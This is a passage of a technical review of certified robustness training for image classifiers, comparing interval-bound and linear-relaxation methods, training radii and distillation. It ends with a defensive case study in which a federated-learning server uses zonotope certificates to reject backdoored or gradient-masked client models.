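IBP is the loosest relaxation in the table and gives the highest certified accuracy, 16.6 points above CROWN. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training. IBP came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network, and CROWN-IBP led by 0.7 points in the other.

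Training with hBox gave a certified accuracy 3.1 points lower than training with IBP, and the reason must lie in the optimisation. hBox certifies every input that IBP certifies on the same network, so the best network for hBox has at least as high a certified accuracy as the best one for IBP. Gradient descent must therefore have found worse weights with hBox.

Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties that make a relaxation hard to train with. One is discontinuity, where a tiny change in the weights makes the bound jump. CROWN has this problem because it switches between two lower lines for an unstable ReLU. An example is the output $1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$, where the input $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and $w$ is a trainable constant. For $w$ near zero, the true minimum is 1. CROWN finds this minimum exactly when $w$ is just below zero, because it uses the line 0. If $w$ rises just above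 zero, CROWN switches to the line $x+w$, and its lower bound falls to about 0. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect it, so gradient descent can step across and end up with a much worse bound.

The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. The researchers shifted the first layer's weights by an amount $\delta$ and wrote the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in $\delta$. With IBP the bounds are piecewise linear. With DeepZ and CROWN, the slope $u/(u-l)$ also depends on the weights, and the possible degree of the polynomials multiplies from layer to layer. For three affine layers of 100 units with ReLUs between them, it can reach $6\times100^2$, or 60,000. Functions of such high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. But 60,000 is an upper limit, and the bounds of a real network may be much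 easier to optimize.

Of the five relaxations, only IBP is both continuous and insensitive. DeepZ is continuous but sensitive, hBox is insensitive but discontinuous, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP are both discontinuous and sensitive. This pattern fits the results, but the evidence is weak because there are only five relaxations and they also differ in tightness.

A further experiment isolates continuity better. Jovanović's group loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU. One version added a constant 2 at each end. In the others, the added amount rose gradually towards 2 and then jumped back to zero, which made the bounds tighter on average but discontinuous. The constant version reached a certified accuracy of 73.4%. Accuracy rose to 78.3% with few jumps but collapsed to 11.3% with the most frequent jumps, so tighter bounds helped only when jumps were rare. The experiment supports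 the continuity explanation but does not test sensitivity.

The paradox also seems to depend on the radius and the norm. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) found no paradox for $\ell_2$ perturbations, or for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In both cases, the tightest relaxation they compared gave the lowest errors on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, but they did not measure certified accuracy. When Müller and colleagues replaced IBP with CROWN-IBP in their own method at 2/255, certified accuracy fell from 61.0% to 56.7%.

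### A small box around an attack

SABR, short for Small Adversarial Bounding Regions, applies interval bounds to only part of the ball. For each image, it uses PGD to find an altered image with a high loss. It then places a small box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ around that point, moving the box inwards if needed to keep it inside the original ball, and computes the IBP loss for the box. With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary IBP training, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero it becomes adversarial training.

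The worst input may lie outside the small box, so the SABR loss is not a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. The final certificates are still valid, because the verifier checks the trained network over the whole ball. Müller and colleagues computed the exact worst-case margins of a small MNIST network for 100 images. On average, SABR's estimates were closer to these margins than PGD's or IBP's.

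A smaller box reduces the interval widths by more than its size suggests. Suppose that three quarters of the units in a ReLU layer have interval centres spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the rest have centres spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under a formula from the same paper, intervals of half-width $r\le1$ have an average half-width after the ReLU of

$$\tfrac18 r^2+\tfrac14 r.$$

Reducing $r$ by a factor of 10, from 1 to 0.1, reduces this average by a factor of 14, from 0.375 to about 0.026. The average shrinks faster than $r$ because narrow intervals below zero stay below it, and the ReLU turns them into a constant zero. The effect compounds over several layers.

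The position of the box matters as much as its size, because training has to tighten the bounds where the network is most likely to fail. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, SABR had 80.4% clean accuracy and 61.0% certified accuracy. When Müller's group centred the small boxes on the original images instead of near the attacks, clean accuracy rose to 82.5% but certified accuracy fell to 27.4%. Placing the boxes at random gave 28.3% certified accuracy.

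### The verifier affects which training looks best

Müller's group trained CIFAR-10 networks with values of $\lambda$ from 0.0125 to 1 and checked each network with three verifiers: IBP, DeepPoly (a linear relaxation), and MN-BAB (which combines branch and bound with relaxations that cover several ReLUs together).

At $\lambda=1$, the three verifiers certified similar shares of images. As $\lambda$ decreased, the share certified by IBP fell quickly, even though training still used interval bounds. The share certified by DeepPoly fell more slowly. Certified accuracy with MN-BAB rose at first because the networks were becoming more accurate, and fell only when $\lambda$ was too small.

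When these networks are verified with MN-BAB, certification improves as $\lambda$ shrinks, down to a fairly small value. A developer who checked them only with IBP would conclude that small boxes make certification worse. This helps explain why earlier work relied on plain IBP training, since the benefit of weaker regularisation would have been hard to see without a strong verifier.

On a network trained with plain IBP at 8/255, the stronger verifier made hardly any difference. MN-BAB certified 35.30% of the test images, compared with 34.97% in the original evaluation, and its attacks failed on 35.43%. A perfect verifier could therefore have certified at most the remaining 0.13%.

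### Mixing the two losses

MTL-IBP combines attacks and bounds more simply, as a weighted sum of the adversarial and IBP losses:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}}=(1-\alpha)L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Like SABR, the method covers a continuous range from adversarial training to IBP training. A loss with this property is called expressive.

Melis and colleagues list these methods' CIFAR-10 results, in percent, from the CTBENCH benchmark, which trained them all in one software library.

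| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP beats plain IBP by 11 points in clean accuracy and 8 points in certified accuracy. At 8/255, it improves clean accuracy by almost 6 points but certified accuracy by only 0.13 points.

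The mixed methods work best with much more of the interval loss at 8/255 than at 2/255, so they behave more like plain IBP at the larger radius. Müller's group used small boxes with $\lambda=0.1$ at 2/255 and large ones with $\lambda=0.7$ at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used $\alpha=0.004$ for MTL-IBP at the smaller radius and 0.5 at the larger. Even a weight of 0.004 can have an effect because the IBP loss is very large on a network with loose bounds.

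### The price in accuracy

De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared adversarial training with four certified training methods that use bounds instead of attacks. They measured error rates on clean images and under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best certified method's error rate was up to 25 percentage points higher than adversarial training's on clean images and up to 15 points higher under attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points. Certified training therefore often reduced robustness, at least as measured by attacks, although it is meant to guarantee it.

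De Bartolomeis and colleagues also varied the radius, using $\ell_2$ perturbations on CIFAR-10 and on artificial data whose two classes lie on spheres, one inside the other. The gap between the training methods grew with the radius on both datasets. On the artificial data, it also grew as the spheres moved closer together, reaching as much as 30 percentage points on clean data and 35 under attack. They suggest that unstable ReLUs are responsible, because it is hard to avoid having more of them when the radius is larger or the classes are closer together.

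Certified training sometimes gives higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training. On MNIST with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 0.1, their best certified method made fewer errors under attack than adversarial training did. Melis and colleagues report a similar result at 0.3, where their certified network reached 94.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and an adversarially trained one reached 93.83%.

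Certified training can also help a network resist attacks when certificates are not the goal. Training against one-step attacks takes little compute, but it can fail suddenly, leaving a network that resists one-step attacks and has almost no accuracy under PGD. De Palma and colleagues showed that an expressive loss can prevent this. In some settings with shallower networks and longer training, networks trained with plain IBP resisted attacks better at large CIFAR-10 radii than those trained with ten-step PGD. Certified training therefore does not always weaken robustness to attacks, although it usually did in the comparisons on colour photographs.

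### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

In knowledge distillation, one network (the student) learns partly from the outputs or internal values of another (the teacher). De Palma used it to reduce the accuracy lost in certified training. His method, CC-Dist, uses an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture as the student. It starts from CC-IBP, an expressive loss computed on a mix of the network's outputs under attack and its interval bounds, and adds a penalty for differences between the student's and teacher's values just before the last layer. The penalty covers both the student's values on an attacked image and the interval bounds on those values.

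The table compares the teacher and student on CIFAR-10, in percentages. The certified figures are for the first 500 test images, with a limit of 600 seconds per image.

| Radius | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| 2/255 | Student | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | Student | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |

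At 2/255, the student loses less than 7 points of clean accuracy and less than 3 points of accuracy under attack, and gains 63 points of certified accuracy. At 8/255, it loses 23 points of clean accuracy and about 5 points under attack. That is a large loss of clean accuracy in exchange for certifying about a third of the images, if most inputs in practice will be unaltered.

The teacher may still be the more robust network at 8/255, since its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between its certified accuracy of zero and its 41.62% accuracy under attack. The student's true robust accuracy at this radius is known to within one or two points, so a better verifier could raise its certified accuracy only slightly. At 2/255, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is about 6 points, so better verification could still help.

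Most of the student's certified accuracy comes from the expressive loss rather than from the teacher. Averaged over six training runs at 2/255, distillation raised certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% and clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%. At 8/255 it raised clean accuracy by about one point, while any change in certified accuracy was within the variation between runs. De Palma estimates that verifying the full test set at 2/255 takes about 30 hours for the distilled network and 20 hours for the network trained without a teacher. At 8/255 the distilled network needs about 3 hours.

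Melis and colleagues transfer knowledge through the outputs instead. Their method, AD-CERT, trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image, and adds the ordinary IBP loss. Its certified accuracy was 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, with clean accuracies of 79.21% and 53.69%. De Palma's published networks had slightly lower certified accuracy on the full test set (64.60% and 35.52%) but higher clean accuracy.

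The difference looks larger in a direct comparison by Melis's group, which used the same teacher for both methods and its own training settings. In that comparison, De Palma's method reached only 59.80% certified accuracy at 2/255, almost 5 points below his published result. The group suggests that the choice of teacher is the main remaining difference and acknowledges that more tuning might narrow the gap, so the published figures are a fairer guide to what De Palma's method can do.

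A small difference between any of these methods, such as a lead of half a point, could come from more thorough tuning. De Palma states that he chose training settings using the same images on which he reports results, as earlier work had done, and this tends to make the reported accuracies too high. Tuning could hardly account for the gap of more than 60 points between teacher and student at 2/255.

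### Networks with a built-in limit on change

SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, has the best certified accuracy in these comparisons at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It is 1-Lipschitz in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which means no output can change by more than the largest change to any input value. If every input value changes by at most $\epsilon$, the correct class's score can fall by at most $\epsilon$ and a wrong class's score can rise by at most $\epsilon$. The prediction therefore cannot change if the correct class leads by more than $2\epsilon$ on the original image. At 8/255, a lead above 0.063 is enough, and checking it takes a single run of the network.

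In the results De Palma compiled, SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255, almost 5 points above his own network, and a similar clean accuracy of 54.84%. At 2/255 the order reverses, with SortNet certified at 56.94% and De Palma's network at 64.60%.

Müller and colleagues point out that the built-in guarantee also applies to only one kind of perturbation at a time. De Palma describes other 1-Lipschitz designs as very effective for $\ell_2$ perturbations. He also notes that additional generated training images further improve SortNet's results at 8/255.

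De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit at 8/255. Their certified accuracy rose only from 35.28% with plain IBP to 35.84% with AD-CERT, despite large changes in the training loss. But these methods all use the same seven-layer architecture and rely on interval bounds, so the limit may come from either of those rather than from ReLU networks in general.

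## Experiments with different radii for training and verification

Most of the networks compared so far were trained and verified at the same radius. Verifying a network below its training radius usually raises certified accuracy by a few percentage points, but verifying it slightly above that radius can remove almost every certificate.

### Verifying above the training radius

Maleki and colleagues trained small convolutional MNIST networks at a radius of 0.1 and verified two of them at both 0.1 and 0.15 on 300 test images. The table gives their results in percent. The certificates come from SOCP because $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN ran out of memory at 0.15.

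| Training method | Clean | Certified at 0.1 | PGD at 0.1 | Certified at 0.15 | PGD at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 97.67 | 94.33 | 94.67 | 8.00 | 32.00 |
| DeepPoly | 98.00 | 94.67 | 94.67 | 7.33 | 34.33 |

Part of this fall is real fragility, and part may be due to the verifier's imprecision. For the CROWN-IBP network, the percentages correspond to 283 certified images at 0.1 and 24 at 0.15, a loss of 259. At 0.15, only 96 images (32%) withstand PGD. Even if all 96 are among the 283, PGD must have found adversarial examples for at least 187 images that have a certificate at 0.1, so real fragility explains at least 72% of the lost certificates. At most 72 of the lost certificates (28%) belong to images that are undecided at 0.15. A better verifier might certify some of these images, but it could not raise certified accuracy above 32%. For the DeepPoly network, fragility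 explains at least 69% of the loss.

Each of these 187 images has a proof of robustness at 0.1 and a counterexample within 0.15, so its true robust radius lies between those values. The theory section suggested that training might bunch true robust radii just above the training radius, and this happened here for well over half the test images.

The PGD-trained MNIST network in CTBENCH may lack certificates mostly because the verifier could not prove robustness that the network has. By contrast, Maleki's networks had almost no undecided images at their training radius, and at larger radii they lost certificates mostly because they were no longer robust.

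### Verifying below the training radius

Maleki's group also verified seven networks at their training radius and at a smaller one. The training radius is 0.3 for the MNIST networks and 2/255 for the CIFAR-10 networks. Dual-WK is a training method that uses a linear bound Wong and Kolter derived from the dual problem. Each pair of figures is the certified accuracy by SOCP followed by the accuracy under PGD, in percent.

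| Network | Clean | At the smaller radius | At the training radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| IBP | 99.00 | 83.33 / 86.00 | 71.67 / 78.33 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.67 | 88.33 / 90.00 | 83.33 / 85.67 |
| DeepPoly | 98.00 | 88.00 / 90.33 | 82.33 / 85.67 |
| Dual-WK | 82.00 | 61.67 / 62.67 | 51.00 / 51.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | | 1/255 | 2/255 |
| CROWN-IBP | 54.00 | 50.00 / 51.00 | 39.50 / 39.50 |
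| DeepPoly | 59.50 | 49.00 / 51.00 | 36.50 / 38.00 |
| Dual-WK | 42.00 | 38.50 / 39.00 | 29.00 / 31.50 |

Certified accuracy rises by 5 to 12 points on MNIST and by 9.5 to 12.5 points on CIFAR-10. Most of this gain is real robustness, since accuracy under PGD rises too. The IBP network on MNIST also becomes easier to verify. Its certified accuracy rises by 11.67 points and its accuracy under PGD by only 7.67, so the undecided share shrinks from 6.67% to 2.67%.

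A smaller verification radius cannot lift certified accuracy above clean accuracy. The CROWN-IBP network on CIFAR-10 classifies only 54% of the unaltered images correctly, and it is certified on 50% at 1/255. At 2/255, its certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD are both 39.50%, so its true robust accuracy on these 200 images is exactly 39.50%, and a better verifier could not raise the certified figure. A defender who only needs protection at 1/255 might do better with a network trained at a smaller radius, which could keep more clean accuracy, but Maleki's group did not test one.

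For each of the four training methods, the table lists identical clean accuracies for the MNIST networks trained at 0.1 and at 0.3: 99.00%, 97.67%, 98.00% and 82.00%. Separately trained networks would be unlikely to match for all four methods, and a larger training radius normally lowers clean accuracy somewhat, so comparisons between the two training radii call for caution.

If the rows are correct, the CROWN-IBP entries labelled 0.1 and 0.3 cannot be the same network. The network labelled 0.3 is certified at 0.2 on 88.33% of the images, and those certificates also hold at 0.15, but the one labelled 0.1 withstands PGD at 0.15 on only 32.00% of the same images. The same argument applies to DeepPoly. IBP and Dual-WK have no results at 0.15, so a single network listed under both labels could have produced all the figures for each method. A copying error in the clean column or a wrong label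 seems plausible. Comparisons between radii for one listed network are safer, but results at intermediate radii such as 0.12 would make the sharp drop between 0.1 and 0.15 more convincing.

### Training above the target on purpose

Training at a larger radius than the target is one precaution against robustness failing just beyond the training radius. Shi and colleagues did this on MNIST to reduce overfitting, training at 0.2 for a target of 0.1 and at 0.4 for a target of 0.3. The resulting networks had 97.95% certified accuracy at 0.1 and 93.10% at 0.3.

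A linear network shows why this can help. Suppose the verifier's lower bound on the correct class's lead is

$$m - k\epsilon,$$

where $m$ is the lead on the original image and $k$ is how quickly the bound falls as the radius grows. A certificate at 0.1 requires $m$ to exceed $0.1k$. If training at 0.2 succeeds, every training image has a lead of at least $0.2k$. A test image can then have half that lead and still be certified at 0.1. Training at 0.1 only requires a lead of $0.1k$, so a test image that does slightly worse than the training images may lose its certificate.

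The drawback of training at a larger radius is that the network has to meet a stricter requirement than the defender needs. Two images from different classes can both be robust at 0.1 only if some pixel differs between them by more than 0.2, since otherwise their balls overlap. At 0.2, some pixel must differ by more than 0.4. Overlap is an extreme case, and more often the larger radius worsens the over-regularisation of IBP training, which makes the network less accurate on clean images. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, clean error was 1.16% after training at 0.2 and 2.33% after training at 0.4.

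It is less clear how much training at a radius larger than the test radius helps. Shi's group did not report MNIST networks trained at the test radius for comparison. On CIFAR-10, earlier work had trained at 1.1 times the test radius, but Shi's group found that this made little difference compared with using equal radii.

Results for adversarial training are similar. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested training radii of 1.1 and 1.2 times the evaluation radius of 8/255 and concluded that tuning the training radius can improve robustness marginally. Going from 1.1 to 1.2 changed robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points. However, the paper measured robustness to attacks, and the training radius could have a larger effect on certification. Adversarially trained networks tend to be certifiable only at radii well below their training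 radius, so training at a larger radius might make more inputs certifiable at the target radius.

### Letting a search choose the training radius

Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search to set the training radius to between one and two times the verification radius. The search also tuned about a dozen other settings to find the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. The group then estimated how much of the variation in predicted performance each setting explained.

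The training radius was one of the more influential settings. It helped control the trade-off for SABR on every benchmark analysed, and for MTL-IBP on many of them. For plain IBP, it was highly influential on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, where larger training radii gave higher certified accuracy.

The individual configurations are harder to interpret because the search changed everything at once. The table shows three of the best IBP configurations for each CIFAR-10 radius. The third column gives the weight of the ordinary, clean loss at the end of the period in which the radius grows, and the remaining weight goes to the IBP loss. The clean-loss weight is calculated from the listed settings, assuming that the listed end value is a multiple of the starting value, as in the group's description of the search.

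| Verification radius | Training radius | Final weight of clean loss | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2.50/255 | 0.89 | 75.26% | 54.29% |
| 2/255 | 2.05/255 | 0.51 | 71.40% | 55.54% |
| 2/255 | 2.00/255 | 0.18 | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| 8/255 | 8.06/255 | 0.72 | 62.20% | 28.33% |
| 8/255 | 8.00/255 | 0.50 | 56.87% | 32.83% |
| 8/255 | 11.74/255 | 0.46 | 50.98% | 35.35% |

In the last two rows, the weight of the clean loss is nearly the same, but the training radius increases by almost half. Certified accuracy rises by 2.5 points and clean accuracy falls by 5.9 points, as expected from a larger radius. At 2/255, however, the model trained with the largest radius has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest certified accuracy. The IBP loss covers a larger ball for that model, but it makes up only about a tenth of the total loss.

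SABR shows a similar interaction at 8/255. The configuration with the highest certified accuracy used a factor of exactly 1, while two with higher clean accuracy used about 1.5. The search compensated for the smaller factor by bounding a larger part of the ball. The small boxes had half the training radius in the first configuration and about a third of it in the other two.

For SABR and MTL-IBP, the search could also set a separate factor for the attack radius, between 1 and 3. The MTL-IBP configuration with the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 used a factor of 1.17 for the training radius and 2.27 for the attack radius. A larger attack radius puts more emphasis on the adversarial part of the loss. A single training radius therefore does not fully describe such a network, since two networks "trained for 2/255" may have been trained on quite different perturbations.

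### A different radius for each image

Any fixed training radius is too large for some images and too small for others. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, propose choosing it separately for each image and updating it as the network learns. Let $R(x,\epsilon)$ be the IBP upper bound on the largest lead of any wrong class. It is continuous and never falls as $\epsilon$ grows, so the certified radius is the point where it reaches zero. Each training step works as follows:

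1. If the network misclassifies the image, set its radius to zero.
2. If IBP certifies the image at a preset maximum radius, use that maximum.
3. Otherwise, search numerically for the radius $\mathcal{E}(x)$ at which $R(x,\mathcal{E}(x))=0$.
4. Compute the IBP loss at the chosen radius and update the weights.

The method pushes each certified radius outwards from wherever it currently is. By the implicit function theorem, the radius changes with the weights $\theta$ according to

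$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{E}}{\partial\theta} = -\,\frac{\partial R/\partial\theta}{\partial R/\partial\epsilon}.$$

The denominator is positive wherever the bound is strictly increasing, so any small weight change that lowers $R$ at the current radius also increases the radius. In practice, training minimises the IBP loss instead of $R$ because it is easier to optimise. Two search iterations per training step are enough. Each step then takes about 3.3 times as long as one with a fixed radius, although total running time on CIFAR-10 rose only from 6.1 to 7.2 hours.

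The table compares this method on CIFAR-10 with the fixed-radius IBP training of Shi's group. IBP provides all the certificates. The average certified radius covers radii up to 8.8/255.

| Training | Clean | Certified at 8/255 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 48.94% | 34.97% | 3.63/255 |
| Fixed radius, 80% clean loss | 62.84% | 23.71% | 3.58/255 |
| Adaptive radius | 62.21% | 26.61% | 3.68/255 |
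| Adaptive radius, 25% clean loss | 64.63% | 24.41% | 3.63/255 |

When the training objective includes no clean loss, the adaptive network has 13 points higher clean accuracy than the fixed-radius network and 8 points lower certified accuracy at 8/255. Much of this difference reflects the usual trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, which the fixed-radius network can also make if most of its training loss is clean loss. When the two networks have about the same clean accuracy, the adaptive network's certified accuracy at 8/255 is still 2.9 points higher, which is a fairer measure of the method's advantage.

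A simpler variant skips the search. It gives misclassified images a radius of zero and all others the maximum. This raised clean accuracy from 48.94% to 54.35%, and the average certified radius was 3.73/255, slightly more than with the full method. So a good part of the benefit seems to come from no longer requiring robustness on images that the network misclassifies.

The effect depends on the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, the adaptive method raised clean accuracy from 25.08% to 32.66% and lowered certified accuracy from 17.29% to 12.42%. On MNIST, clean accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points and certified accuracy at 0.3 was practically unchanged.

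### Curves that cross

Nurlanov and colleagues also plotted certified accuracy against the radius, and found that their networks do better at small radii and worse at large ones. Raising the noise level in randomised smoothing instead lowers accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. On CIFAR-10, the fixed-radius and adaptive networks trained without clean loss have almost the same average certified radius, even though the fixed-radius network has higher certified accuracy at 8/255 and much lower clean accuracy.

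The curves must cross between 0 and 8/255. Straight lines through the values at these two radii cross at about 5/255, where both networks would have a certified accuracy of about 40%. The real curves are probably close to these lines, because the areas under the lines, extended to 8.8/255, nearly match the reported averages. If so, the adaptive network is the better choice for changes of up to 2/255, and the fixed-radius network is better for changes of up to 8/255.

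A curve would also have revealed the collapse in Maleki's MNIST networks, which can't be seen from the certified accuracy of 94% at 0.1 alone. Testing five or six radii between 0.1 and 0.15 would show whether certificates disappear gradually or nearly all at once. SOCP would take about 43 seconds per image for each radius. For networks that IBP can certify well, additional radii take very little compute.

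## Case reports: defenders who used certificates to judge a model

A defender can use certified accuracy to decide whether to accept a model that someone else has trained. Zizzo and colleagues tested this in federated learning. Certified accuracy clearly separated an honestly trained MNIST model from two tampered ones at a verification radius of 0.1, but it was zero for all three at 0.25, the radius used in training.

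### Federated learning with dishonest participants

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays with its owners, such as phone users or hospitals. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a guide published by the European Union (2025), describes the usual procedure:

1. A central server sends the current model to the participants, known as clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data.
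3. The clients send back their new parameters but keep the data.
4. The server combines the parameters into one model and starts the next round.

The server has no access to the training data, so it cannot check directly whether a client followed instructions. According to the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), servers commonly look for suspicious updates by measuring each one's distance from the combined model or the best known model.

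Zizzo's server limited the influence of outliers by taking the median of the submitted values for each parameter. In the simulation, 175 of the 500 clients (35%) were malicious, and the server chose five clients at random each round. The median works if at most two of the five are malicious, because it then lies within the range of the honest values. Malicious clients would be expected to have a majority in about 23% of rounds. The median gives no protection in those rounds, so the server also has to test the combined model.

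The server had asked for adversarial training, but the attackers supplied a model with a hidden weakness that still did well against PGD. Zizzo's group built two such models for each dataset. The backdoored model misclassifies images that contain a particular faint pattern. In the distilled model, the gradients that PGD follows vanish, so PGD fails to find adversarial examples even where they exist.

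Certified training would have made honest clients' models easier to verify. Zizzo and colleagues decided against asking clients for it because it lowers accuracy and nobody had yet worked out how to do it well in federated learning.

### Verification with zonotopes

The server used DeepZ, a verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines and represents the possible values of each unit as a zonotope:

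$$\hat{x} = \eta_0 + \sum_i \eta_i e_i, \qquad -1 \le e_i \le 1.$$

Here $\eta_0$ is the centre, and each $e_i$ is a noise symbol that stands for one source of variation. Units that depend on the same input share its symbol, so their variations can cancel.

Zizzo and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0 and 0.5 and a layer that computes $2x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. The inputs become $0.25+0.25e_1$ and $0.25+0.25e_2$, and the layer's outputs are exactly

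$$0.75+0.5e_1+0.25e_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.25e_1-0.25e_2.$$

The first output is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, which makes its ReLU unstable. DeepZ halves the expression and adds 0.125, along with a new symbol for the approximation error:

$$0.125+0.125e_1-0.125e_2+0.125e_3.$$

If the next unit subtracts this from the first output, the zonotope gives a lower bound of −0.25 for the result. Plain intervals give −0.5, and the true minimum is 0.

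Every unstable ReLU adds a symbol, so DeepZ becomes slower as well as less precise as the radius grows. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses the same rule. Singh and colleagues widened DeepZ's limits slightly so that rounding errors don't invalidate a certificate.

In its developers' tests, DeepZ certified 95% of the tested images for an MNIST network trained with PGD at a radius of 0.3, but only at a radius of 0.04. Zizzo's server, using DeepZ, would therefore probably certify an honest model well below its training radius, but perhaps not at that radius.

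### The acceptance rule

The server kept 1,000 MNIST images and 100 CIFAR-10 images for certification, and 5,000 more from each dataset for other tests. The clients did not train on any of these images. CIFAR-10 had fewer certification images because each takes longer to verify. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) points out that defences based on extra data at the server depend on the quality of that data.

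After each round, the server measures the combined model's accuracy on unaltered images, its accuracy under PGD and its certified accuracy. It also computes the certified loss, which for one image is

$$L = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{q\ne y} \mathrm{upper}(z_q-z_y)\Big).$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct class's score, $z_q$ is a wrong class's score, and "upper" means the largest difference the zonotope allows. The loss is zero if DeepZ certifies the image and otherwise measures how far the proof falls short. The server averages this loss over the certification images.

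The server accepts the new model if every accuracy is at least 90% of its value in the previous round and the certified loss has changed by no more than 10%. Otherwise, the server skips the round.

### Three models at three radii

The first table gives the accuracies for both datasets, in percent. The last three columns are certified accuracies.

| Model | Clean | PGD | Smallest radius | Middle radius | Training radius |
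|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Honest | 98.78 | 92.03 | 91.4 | 33.4 | 0.0 |
| Distilled | 97.23 | 95.22 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Backdoored | 98.81 | 94.10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | | 8/255 | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| Honest | 72.71 | 40.24 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Distilled | 78.35 | 44.17 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Backdoored | 74.70 | 32.47 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

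The second table gives the average certified loss at the same radii.

| Model | Smallest radius | Middle radius | Training radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, honest | 0.15 | 2.72 | 32.96 |
| MNIST, distilled | 8,500 | 20,000 | 44,000 |
| MNIST, backdoored | 50.81 | 96.47 | 202.43 |
| CIFAR-10, honest | 0.13 | 596 | 5,400 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 2.1 million | 95 million | 370 million |
| CIFAR-10, backdoored | 1.14 | 2,300 | 15,000 |

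Both tampered MNIST models did better against PGD than the honest one, so a server that relied on PGD would have accepted them. Certified accuracy at the training radius doesn't help either. The honest model scores zero there because adversarial training does little to tighten a verifier's bounds. The threshold for passing is 90% of the honest model's score, which is also zero, so every model passes that part of the test.

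PGD alone might have caught the backdoored CIFAR-10 model. Its PGD accuracy of 32.47% is only 81% of the honest model's. If the honest figures came from the previous round, the server would have rejected the backdoored model without any certificates. The distilled model would have passed the PGD test on both datasets.

### Verifying at a smaller radius

One remedy is to verify the model at a smaller radius than the one used in training. At a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, the rule requires a certified accuracy of at least 82.3%, which is 90% of the untampered model's 91.4%. Both tampered models score zero and fail.

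However, the guarantee also stops at 0.1, although the clients trained the model to withstand changes of up to 0.25. On MNIST, the backdoor pattern changes pixels by at most 0.1, so it cannot alter the prediction for an image certified at that radius. On CIFAR-10, it changes them by up to 6/255, well beyond the certified 1/255. The drop in certified accuracy from 60% to 41% is a useful warning, but the pattern could still fool the model on all 41 certified images.

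An honest model also has to pass reliably at the smaller radius. The honest MNIST model's certified accuracy falls by 58 points between radii 0.1 and 0.15, and at 0.15 the rule allows a drop of only 3.3 points from one round to the next. If certified accuracy falls roughly linearly between the two radii, an honest update that shortened every certified radius by 0.003 would fail. A radius where the honest model's certified accuracy is high and fairly flat would give fewer false alarms.

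### Using the certified loss

Zizzo and colleagues also propose using the certified loss, which still distinguishes the models at the training radius. On MNIST at 0.25, the honest model's average loss is 32.96, so the rule accepts values between about 29.7 and 36.3. The tampered models' losses, 202 and 44,000, are far above this range.

Unlike a certificate, a positive loss proves nothing about any input. The honest model could have a loss of 32.96 whether it was robust at 0.25 on most of the images or on none of them. The loss also depends on the scale of the network's outputs, so multiplying them all by ten would multiply the loss by ten without changing any predictions. Distillation makes the distilled model's outputs unusually large, which explains some of its very large loss.

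The ratio of the backdoored model's loss to the honest model's also falls as the radius grows. On MNIST, it is about 340 at 0.1, 35 at 0.15 and 6 at 0.25. On CIFAR-10, it falls from about 9 to 4 to 3. This is probably because more of the loss at larger radii comes from DeepZ's imprecision, which affects every model. A server that uses the certified loss may therefore still do better with a smaller radius.

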